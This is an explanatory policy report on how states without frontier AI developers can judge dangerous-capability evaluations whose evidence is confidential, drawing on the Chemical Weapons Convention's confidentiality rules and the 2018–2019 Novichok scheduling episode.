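# How states can judge AI danger thresholds when the evidence is confidential

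## What does evidence of a dangerous AI capability contain, and why is some of it secret?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies build them. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually test whether it can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The company compares the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards, a pause or a ban should take effect.

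These decisions matter well beyond the company's home country. A developer state has legal authority over a company that builds frontier AI models. An outside state is affected by frontier AI but has no such company under its authority. Criminals can use a model against hospitals in an outside state as easily as in a developer state, but the outside state is in a weaker position when it asks for evidence. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the pledge's clause on openness, under which companies may withhold details whose publication would increase risk or give away too much commercial information, but should still share them with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments". Because an outside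 state is not the home government of any of these companies, it sees the withheld details only if a company or a developer state decides to trust it.

### The layers of an evaluation file

The full record of an evaluation can be divided into seven layers: the verdict, the threshold figure, the method, the test items, the transcripts, access to the model itself, and the known weaknesses in its safeguards. The deeper layers better help a reader judge whether the verdict is sound, but they also contain more that someone could use to cause harm.

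The verdict states whether the model has reached the threshold, and companies normally publish it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends generally publishing high-level findings, except those that would themselves confirm a new biological threat or an exploitable flaw in a model. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this guidance comes from the firms whose models are being tested.

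The threshold figure is the score or other measure that separates "reached" from "not reached". Often the public never sees one, and sometimes none exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its members' cyber thresholds, which are stated in words. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a less skilled one. Uplift means the help a model gives beyond what other resources already offer. The Forum accepts that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle that question.

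Where a figure exists, an attacker gains very little from knowing it. The reasoning behind it is more sensitive because it rests on a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what steps, and at which step AI help would make the difference. A complete threat model can resemble a plan for an attack. If a government has contributed knowledge about a real hostile group, the text may also reveal how the government got that knowledge, which is the usual argument for protecting intelligence sources.

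The method covers the format of the test, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the elicitation. Elicitation is testers' use of tools, prompting or extra training to draw out the most a model can do. In cyber tests, it includes giving the model direct access to hacking tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that different developers' results are hard to compare because there is no standard approach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

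A test's answer format can hide a model's improvement over its predecessor. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

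There are two reasons to keep parts of the method secret. Prompts and tools that bring out a harmful ability would also help someone misuse the model. The scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) may be a trade secret. Neither reason applies to the number of attempts or the size of the computing budget.

Test items are the questions and tasks used in an evaluation. Some are dangerous to publish because their answers would explain how to make a weapon. Others are harmless to read but lose their value once public, because they can end up in the training data of later models, which would then be tested on material they were trained on. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this contamination only by withholding a large proportion of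 each test set. It suggests that, instead of publishing hazardous items, evaluators describe how they built and validated the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples.

Transcripts record what the model did, step by step, and show whether it failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or ran out of time with the solution half finished. They may also name specific pathogens, expose scaffolding or show how a safeguard failed (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Outside evaluators therefore often get a substitute for the transcripts. For example, OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

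Access to the model lets an outsider run new tests instead of relying on reports of earlier ones, but it also creates risks of theft and misuse. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture, and deeper access could in principle help someone reconstruct part of the model. Evaluators also often need a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse that version.

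The case for secrecy is strongest for known weaknesses in the safeguards, such as a method that reliably gets around a model's refusals. The Frontier Model Forum would share these details only with those who need them for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies, until the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period (it suggests 12 months) has passed. Even a well-placed examiner may have incomplete evidence about safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from verifying the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

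### Which reasons for secrecy invite abuse

Trade secrecy is the easiest reason to abuse, because the company that claims it usually also decides how far it extends. Companies describe their training datasets as commercially sensitive, for example, and a dataset that competitors lack is a real advantage. But Belfield also records the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. An outsider who sees only a blacked-out passage cannot tell which motive led the company to withhold it.

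National security is a similarly weak ground for secrecy, and officials as well as companies can invoke it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI transparency, lets developers redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that the developer must give reasons for a redaction and keep the hidden text for at least five years. But legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later inquiry could still examine the hidden text, but the law doesn't require an independent auditor to read it before then.

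Pathogen data and working jailbreaks should stay secret because they could help attackers. That danger becomes a pretext when a company uses it to withhold facts no attacker could use, such as how many questions a test contained. Companies also have good reason to keep test questions off the internet, where they could end up in a model's training data. But a company could still show a few to a foreign official in a closed room, since reading them there does not put them into anyone's training data. Reed and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which included no sample from a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Readers therefore could not tell whether the test required simple recall or planning.

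Misconduct in other industries justifies some suspicion of what companies report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They note that an AI company can mislead more subtly by reporting only the results obtained with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone got around them. When details are too hazardous to publish, they recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a national AI security institute, and publish that party's statement alongside the results.

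### Three questions an outside state may ask

An outside state may want to know whether the threshold is set at the right level, whether the model has crossed it, or whether the test could have detected the capability if the model had it. Answering each question requires different parts of the evidence file.

| Layer | Is the threshold in the right place? | Has the model crossed it? | Could the test have found the capability? |
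|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Not needed | The claim to check | Not enough |
| Threshold figure and threat model | Essential | Figure essential | Useful for judging coverage |
| Method | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Test items | A sample helps | A sample, to judge relevance | A sample, to judge difficulty |
| Transcripts | Not needed | Useful for checking scores | Essential for explaining failures |
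| Access to the model | Not needed | The best independent check | The best independent check |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Not needed | Only if the threshold counts safeguards | Only if safeguards were on during the test |

Whether the threshold is in the right place is largely a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a government can make much of that assessment from public documents. Two thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's collection involve protected targets. One of Meta's concerns an automated break-in to a corporate network protected according to best practice, for example with every software patch installed. OpenAI's "High" level includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A country whose hospitals run old, unpatched software could suffer badly from a model that reaches neither threshold. Its government could raise this objection without seeing secret transcripts,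 but it would need the threat model to learn whether anyone had considered such targets.

To judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, a state needs the figure, the score, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model. It also needs to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard and found that none of the three set out concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions or gave full details of elicitation. A state needs the elicitation details most of all to judge whether the test could have found the capability.

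### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 cyber tasks and five attempts at each. A task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the threshold is 20 solved tasks. With ordinary elicitation, the model solves 17, so the evaluator reports that it has not reached the threshold. With stronger elicitation, meaning better tools and a larger computing budget, the same model solves 24, so the evaluator reports that it has. The evaluator is honest in both cases, but a government told only whether the model reached the threshold cannot tell that the result depended on the choice of elicitation.

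Real tests show gaps of this kind. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

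Those two rates also show that an evaluator can change the verdict by changing the scoring rule, even if the model, tasks and budget stay the same. If each attempt at a task independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. At 30% per attempt, it is 1 − 0.70⁵, or about 83%. If the evaluator instead required three successes out of five, the model with a 30% chance per attempt would pass the task only about 16% of the time.

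Chance also affects the score. ISED recommends that almost every evaluation report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. The 95% interval is about 29% to 58% for a score of 17 out of 40, and about 45% to 74% for 24 out of 40. Both ranges include the threshold of 20 tasks, or 50%, so neither result would settle whether the model is above or below the threshold for cyber tasks of this type.

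Saving money is a weak reason for a small token budget here. AISI's runs cost around $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so the 200 runs in the invented test would cost roughly $2,000, although larger test suites with many repeats cost far more. In one series of tests, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens this rises to about 14 hours. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on the model's ability.

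The curve is a promising thing for an outside state to request because it contains no exploit or pathogen and helps show whether the test could have found the capability. It does not replace the transcripts, because a flat curve can result from poor tools or a model that refuses the task, as well as from a lack of capability.

### Who gets to see which layer

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, published in March 2025, divide the contents of a biological evaluation among three audiences. Tier 1 is for the public and includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for "trusted networks" and includes complete threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and the specifics of elicitation. Tier 3 stays private and includes particular vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

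Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the details of elicitation made public, but there was too little consensus to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators might publish the hours they spent on elicitation or their general approach, such as the use of tools. In the invented example, a government could then see that a stronger attempt was possible, but not what the result would have been.

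The tier for many items can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, partly because there should be less to hide. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This arrangement partly suits an outside state, because a false reassurance could leave it unprotected and reassuring verdicts would come with more evidence. However, it serves the state poorly if it wants to contest a ban or a restricted release. The tiers also leave open whether an outside state belongs to a trusted network, since the Forum's list includes "relevant government agencies" but doesn't specify which countries' agencies.

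In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that cover what an external evaluator can do, whereas reporting tiers cover documents. Their proposal was a response to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Put questions and read the answers and reasoning, including on versions without safety training | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
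| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also retrain the model on chosen data, change its output settings and see word probabilities | Also a detailed account of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

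According to the proposal, AL1 supports at most basic assurance, because evaluators who question a model from the outside cannot try every way of drawing out an ability. Retraining the model at AL2 gives a more reliable upper bound on its abilities. The proposal describes AL2 as clearly within companies' reach already, but as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, might eventually make such access safer. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than even the lowest level calls for.

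An outside state will not get the deeper layers of evidence through publication, which leaves four other routes. Under confidential circulation, every member of a treaty receives the evidence and accepts common rules for protecting it. A cleared national representative is chosen by a state, passes vetting, and sees the evidence on the state's behalf. A trusted intermediary examines the evidence and reports a judgement to governments that cannot see it. A technical check uses equipment or software to test a claim about the evidence and reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

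## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention share secrets among its members?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether they comply. The OPCW collects yearly reports on chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, and it inspects factories and military sites. It must share some of this information with every member in confidence, so the Convention is a working example of how states can share confidential information.

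Secrecy rules helped to make the inspections acceptable. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written during the negotiations, reported a widely shared view that no earlier arms control treaty had put so much confidential information at risk. Chemical companies feared for their business secrets, and governments feared that inspectors would see military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Some developing countries gave the military risk as their reason for resisting checks. Support was growing in the US administration for a limited right to refuse inspections requested by another state. But Greco also warned that too much secrecy could weaken the confidence on which such treaties depend, as suggested by the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

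The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, sets the basic rules. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) turns the annex into working procedures.

### From a factory to other capitals

Suppose a factory makes an industrial chemical that can also be used to make a weapon. The company reports the amount to its government, which includes the figure in the country's annual declaration to the OPCW. Before sending the declaration, the government gives it a classification level, which sets how strongly every later reader must protect it. The government bases the level on how much damage a leak could do and how much advantage it could give someone, such as a rival company.

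| Level | Expected effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, a company or a citizen | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Possible substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished details of production |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage to the Convention, national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, lists of customers |

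The policy lists annual declarations as examples at all three levels because the state that supplies them chooses the level. Under this rule, called originator control, whoever supplied the information decides on its classification and further release. If a state sends something that looks confidential but has no marking, the OPCW's Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state. The Director-General also makes the final decision on the classification of documents that OPCW staff write. When staff use the factory's figures in a new report, the report normally takes at least the level of its most sensitive source.

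Member states used to have to deliver confidential documents in person. According to an OPCW handbook for national officials (2008), a diplomat brought the document to an appointment at headquarters. Two staff members checked the diplomat's identity card, and the OPCW acknowledged the delivery with a signed form. The OPCW notified member states by fax when they had a document to collect, calling it only "a document" if its title was confidential.

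States can now use an encrypted electronic channel instead. The terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) let each state name up to four users, who can receive documents up to the Highly Protected level. The system records what they do and notifies the sender when the recipient downloads a file.

Inside the OPCW, staff store the declaration in a form that hides which factory it concerns, as far as effective checking allows, and log everyone who has had access to it. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the consent of another, senior staff member, and each copy is numbered.

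Twice a year, the OPCW sends members a batch of redacted declarations from other members. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 35 states received these batches through the electronic channel in 2025. More states may have received them, because members can also collect documents by hand.

### A high classification level does not mean few readers

Under the OPCW policy, a document's classification level determines how readers must handle it. Its scope of dissemination, meaning the people or governments entitled to receive it, is decided separately. The level "does not in itself determine the scope of access", so the most sensitive documents do not necessarily go to the fewest governments.

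The scope of access normally depends on need to know, the rule that recipients get access according to their task. Seniority alone does not give an OPCW official the right to read a declaration, and a seat on an OPCW body does not entitle a state to every document the organisation holds.

Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW annex, however, requires the organisation to routinely give members the data they need to be assured that other members are complying. These data include declarations, general reports on verification results, and anything else the Convention requires all members to receive. The policy treats every member's need to know this information as unconditional, so staff do not have to seek approval each time they share it.

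The government in our example can therefore mark its declaration Highly Protected, but it cannot use the marking to keep the declaration from other members. It also may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. It keeps much more control over publication. The OPCW cannot lower or remove the classification without the state's written consent, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. Even after declassification, the document stays out of public view until it passes a separate release procedure.

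A former possessor of chemical weapons used this control to keep its name from the public. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) lists eight states that had declared chemical weapons. It names seven and calls the other "a State Party", because that state asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. The report still gives the total the eight states declared, about 72,300 tonnes. Paragraph 2(b) covers declarations of weapons as well as factories, so other members have a claim to information that the public does not get.

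The rule matters most to members with little to declare. By the end of 2024, 80 states had reported industrial facilities covered by the Convention. The other 113 members resemble outside states in AI, since they have no such industry to report but could suffer from another country's violation. Paragraph 2(b) gives them the same right to the data as the largest chemical producers.

That right covers only the information described in paragraph 2(b). If a member wants other confidential information for a particular purpose, such as settling a dispute, the Director-General or a senior delegate must confirm the need. The state that supplied the information, or to which it refers, must also agree, so originator control comes close to a veto in these cases.

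### What readers and staff must do

A government that receives the declaration must protect it according to its classification level and use it only in connection with the Convention. It should protect the declaration at least as well as comparable secrets of its own. If the OPCW asks, the government must explain how it handles such information and name the people who have received it.

OPCW employees face separate controls. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory. This gives the state time to object, although the rule itself doesn't give it a veto. Employees also sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids former employees to disclose confidential information they learned on the job, with no time limit.

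The OPCW recorded 25 incidents of member states mishandling confidential information in 2023, and 10 in 2024, after it had trained national officials. These figures count only known handling errors, so they don't measure how often secrets leaked. The OPCW also faced many cyberattacks in 2024, some of them sophisticated and aimed at particular staff members.

### Managed access during inspections

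Inspectors need to see enough of the factory to check the declaration, but they do not need its commercial recipe. Managed access lets the host limit what they see, but the host must still show that it is complying. The term applies especially to challenge inspections, which one member requests of another. An observer from the requesting state may join these if the host agrees. Many of the same protections apply to routine inspections.

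Under the OPCW annex, the host may point out equipment, papers or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors may request only what they need, and they may not record unrelated information they come across by chance. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors consult them during the visit.

Even clothing can carry information, for example in chemical traces, so the OPCW policy allows measures such as changing clothes, leaving personal items outside an area and cleaning equipment more thoroughly. As a last resort, the team leaves the equipment behind. The host receives copies of the material the team takes away. If the host considers something confidential and has not received a copy, the team needs the host's consent to remove it.

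Despite these protections, the host may not object to the inclusion of a fact in the preliminary findings if the inspectors still think, after full consultation, that it is relevant to compliance. Greco describes a similar balance in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which a host could keep inspectors away from a "sensitive point" but had to declare whether the place held any of the weapons that the treaty limited.

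### When a secret gets out

If the factory's figures appear in a newspaper, the home government can allege a breach, and the OPCW policy then obliges the Director-General to investigate. The Director-General must also act without a complaint if there are enough signs of a violation. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of a leak counts as a violation. After a preliminary review, investigators may question staff, examine documents and ask governments how they handled the information. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report.

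People and states directly involved receive the full final report, and any other member can ask for a version without the confidential details. OPCW leaders have used the breach procedure in a politically charged case, after internal documents leaked from the inquiry into the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria.

The penalties for a breach are clearer for individuals than for governments. Current staff face disciplinary action, while former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment or a loss of financial benefits. If the breach is serious, the Director-General may waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A state that appears responsible must help resolve the matter and take suitable legal action at home. The Director-General may also bring the state's conduct before the Executive Council, a smaller governing body of member states, but the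 policy sets no automatic penalty for the state.

Disputes between a member and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five world regions, who serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other OPCW office. The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can also bring a dispute with each other to the Commission, and they can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision.

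None of this guarantees compensation for the factory's owner. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. Before the treaty took effect, an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW discussed compensation for such losses and left the question for further study. The later policy does not specifically require states to compensate anyone, although it allows them to make separate agreements about compensation. An AI company asked to hand over valuable trade secrets could reasonably object to the same terms.

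### Where circulation falls short

Members have a stronger right to see what other states claim than to see how inspectors checked those claims. Paragraph 2(b) lists declarations and general reports on verification, but not reports on individual inspections. The annex allows staff to process an inspection report into a less sensitive form before it leaves the OPCW and the inspected state. The secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, therefore knows more about the checks than most members do.

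That difference matters because declarations are often incomplete or inconsistent. Of the 200 industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend adding information to declarations. Staff also compare what exporting and importing states report about the same shipment. Of 807 transfers large enough to require declaration, 567 (about 70%) showed discrepancies. Poor record-keeping may explain most of these discrepancies, but a member that relied on one country's declaration alone would miss them.

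A state's declaration can leave out a lot, as Syria's did. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities with six warfare agents. OPCW staff had raised 26 issues about the declaration, and 19 remained open. The Director-General reported on them in notes to the Executive Council. The reference number of the last note of 2024 includes the letters HP, apparently for Highly Protected, but the OPCW published its conclusion that Syria's declaration was still not accurate and complete. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the OPCW had also published its conclusion and kept the evidence confidential.

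Protection also varies between states. The policy allows states to meet their duties in different ways, as long as each protects OPCW information at least as well as its own comparable secrets. A government with weak security can meet that standard and still leave a document exposed. The Director-General can ask a state for details of how it handles the information, but a written answer is weaker evidence than an inspection of the state's offices and computers.

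States outside the treaty have no comparable right to the evidence. The OPCW may give confidential information to a non-member government only if the state concerned consents or the members' governing bodies approve. It must also confirm that the recipient can protect the material, and it may set conditions, such as showing the document on a screen during a meeting instead of handing over a copy. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would help an outside state only if that state could join as a full member.

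### What would carry over to AI evaluation files

An AI treaty could also separate how highly information is classified from who receives it. It could require developer states to send every member certain parts of each evaluation file, whatever their classification level. For the invented cyber test described earlier, the required parts could include the threshold, the scoring rule, an account of the elicitation, and the scores at several computing budgets. Some elicitation details would need a high classification level, but members could still receive them.

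The treaty would have to name these items. If it only guaranteed members whatever data they need for assurance, a developer state could argue that the verdict is enough. Chemical declarations report defined substances and quantities, but AI developers have no standard way to report elicitation. Members would need to agree on a reporting form before they could make full use of a right to that information.

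Originator control would carry over to an AI treaty, with governments rather than companies holding it. OPCW rules already let the state, rather than the factory's owner, decide what to classify. This would be useful because an AI company could no longer decide alone how far its trade secrecy extends. Its government might still protect it by classifying too much, and could block publication indefinitely by withholding written consent. The list of items owed to every member would limit the damage, because the government could not withhold those items from other members.

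The OPCW sets classification levels by the damage that disclosure could do to states, companies, citizens and the Convention. Classifying AI evidence would also require a measure of how much the information would help an attacker, which is the most useful criterion for a jailbreak or a pathogen protocol. The staff rules could transfer almost unchanged, but the indefinite duty of silence would matter more than the five-year agreement because some biological information stays dangerous for much longer than five years.

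The timetable would be too slow for decisions about new models. A 30-day notice period that began when the file arrived would last longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The treaty body would need staff who had already completed the notice period. Documents delivered twice a year could inform a later review of a release, but would usually arrive too late to influence the decision.

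Wide circulation is also a poor way to share material that one person could misuse to cause harm. Suppose 193 governments each hold a working jailbreak, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%. Even at 0.1% per government, it is about 18%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why members of a treaty could all receive the scores and methods while far fewer people hold the working attacks.

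Managed access depends much more on physical sites. Its closest AI equivalent is a reading room at the developer's premises, where officials could study transcripts without taking copies, much as chemical inspectors consult plans kept at a factory. Redacted text is harder to manage than a covered machine, because an inspector can see roughly how large the machine is and where it stands, while a blacked-out passage may reveal almost nothing about its contents. A rule like the one in the conventional forces treaty would help by requiring the developer to answer a specific question about anything it withholds, such as whether the model completed the task.

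Sampling is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Chemical inspectors can send a small sample to an outside laboratory, and at the end of 2024 the OPCW had 30 approved laboratories in 25 member states for testing environmental samples. Scientists outside the inspected country can then run their own tests without acquiring the factory's production line. No small sample of an AI model would let an outside laboratory test for every dangerous capability. A copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, would give the laboratory the whole product, so outside testers would probably have to work on a model that stays under the developer's control.

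## How did states agree a chemical limit when the details were dangerous?

In March 2018, an attacker used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, but they were not on its lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In November 2019 the members agreed to add them, even though details about these agents could help someone make a weapon. This is the closest precedent for agreeing an AI capability threshold when the evidence is hazardous.

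### What members could check in the Salisbury case

Nine days after the attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that Russia rejected the accusation and suggested using the treaty's formal procedure for questions between members. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help instead. An OPCW team took blood from the three victims, collected samples around the city and obtained portions of the samples British scientists had already tested.

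On 12 April the OPCW published a two-page *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), in which its team confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name it. The name and structure appeared only in a classified report available to member states. In *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, Wilson (2018), Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, said Britain had asked the organisation to send every member the full report without redactions. That request removed the obstacle that originator control can pose.

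| Question | Public summary | Full report for members |
|---|---|---|
| Which chemical was it? | A toxic chemical that matched Britain's finding | Its name and structure |
| Could someone have tampered with the samples? | A statement that the team kept a full chain of custody | A detailed record of collection, handling and transport |
| Did the laboratories agree? | A statement that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the finding | Two laboratories tested the samples from the city and two others the victims' samples, and all four found the agent |
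| Who made it? | No finding | No finding |

A government with the full report could ask its own chemists whether the structure was plausible for a nerve agent and compare the structure with its own records. Council delegations could also hear OPCW staff present the work on 18 April. The public had to trust the OPCW, although Wilson revealed some of the report's contents in a published speech the same day.

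Wilson acknowledged that the OPCW report did not identify the country or laboratory the agent came from. Britain's case against Russia rested partly on intelligence, including a claim that Russia had tested ways of putting nerve agents on door handles. Other members could not use the report to check that claim.

Russia disputed the chemical findings as well as the accusation. Its embassy in London wrote that Russia would accept the results only if Russian experts took part. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then said Russia had obtained information that a leading laboratory had identified a different agent, BZ. Wilson answered that none of the four laboratories had found BZ in the Salisbury samples.

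Russia's ambassador made a more precise complaint nine months later. Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, argued that the OPCW had no mandate to confirm a national investigation's findings, and that its reports left out the properties that would prove which chemical was present, although British scientists had shown OPCW staff their instrument data. If he was right, members received a conclusion and a careful record of how the team handled the samples, but not the measurements another chemist would need to reach the conclusion independently. A state that receives an AI model's score without the transcripts is in a similar position. Shulgin's public statement cited a paragraph of a confidential report as support, so only governments that held the report could tell whether his criticism was fair.

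The report he cited concerned a second poisoning. In June 2018 Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, fell ill after handling a discarded perfume bottle, and Sturgess died. In a second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the OPCW reported that the chemical was the same as in Salisbury. It could not establish whether the chemical in the two cases came from the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture and it did not know how the bottle had been stored. The OPCW again gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report for all members.

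### Secrecy had helped to create the gap

The Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the Convention's three lists, called schedules. Members use the schedules to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine what to look for. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or as ingredients for them.

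Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. The governments did not try to put the agents on the original list because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. Both fears were reasonable, but their silence meant that until 2020 a laboratory could work with Novichoks without falling under the Schedule 1 rules on declaration and inspection. Members also did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the new rules took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated.

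By then the agents were only partly secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had published structures in a memoir about a decade earlier. The OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) stated that the structure of the chemical used in Salisbury had already appeared in open literature, though no peer-reviewed journal had reported data on it. Published accounts of Novichoks contradicted one another, and Kelle notes that nobody could verify from public information which structures were real.

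The sensitive information was therefore mostly confirmation that one of these published structures worked as a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum has an exception for the same kind of information, findings that would confirm a new biological threat.

In May 2018 the OPCW's Director-General asked the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to review the open literature. He also asked governments for relevant information. Russia sent more than 300 pages covering several hundred compounds, according to Shulgin. The board delivered its report that summer, but Costanzi and Koblentz found that the OPCW had not released it to the public by 2020. Even a review of published material can be sensitive, because experts who sort reliable claims from errors can make scattered information much more useful to a weapon-maker.

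The OPCW (2019) published minutes with the board's main conclusions. The board found no established peaceful use for these chemicals and almost no technical information on some of them. The data inspectors needed to detect the agents, protect themselves and treat anyone exposed were not in the open literature, so the board urged governments to share them with OPCW staff "in a manner minimising any proliferation risk". It also recommended that members consider changing the schedules.

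### Two proposals and one group that failed

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia submitted a rival package of five groups at the end of November. The first two groups were narrower versions of those families. The third was one more Novichok, and the fourth was two families of a different type of nerve agent, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth contained 14 individual chemicals that some authors had described as alternative versions of Novichok agents.

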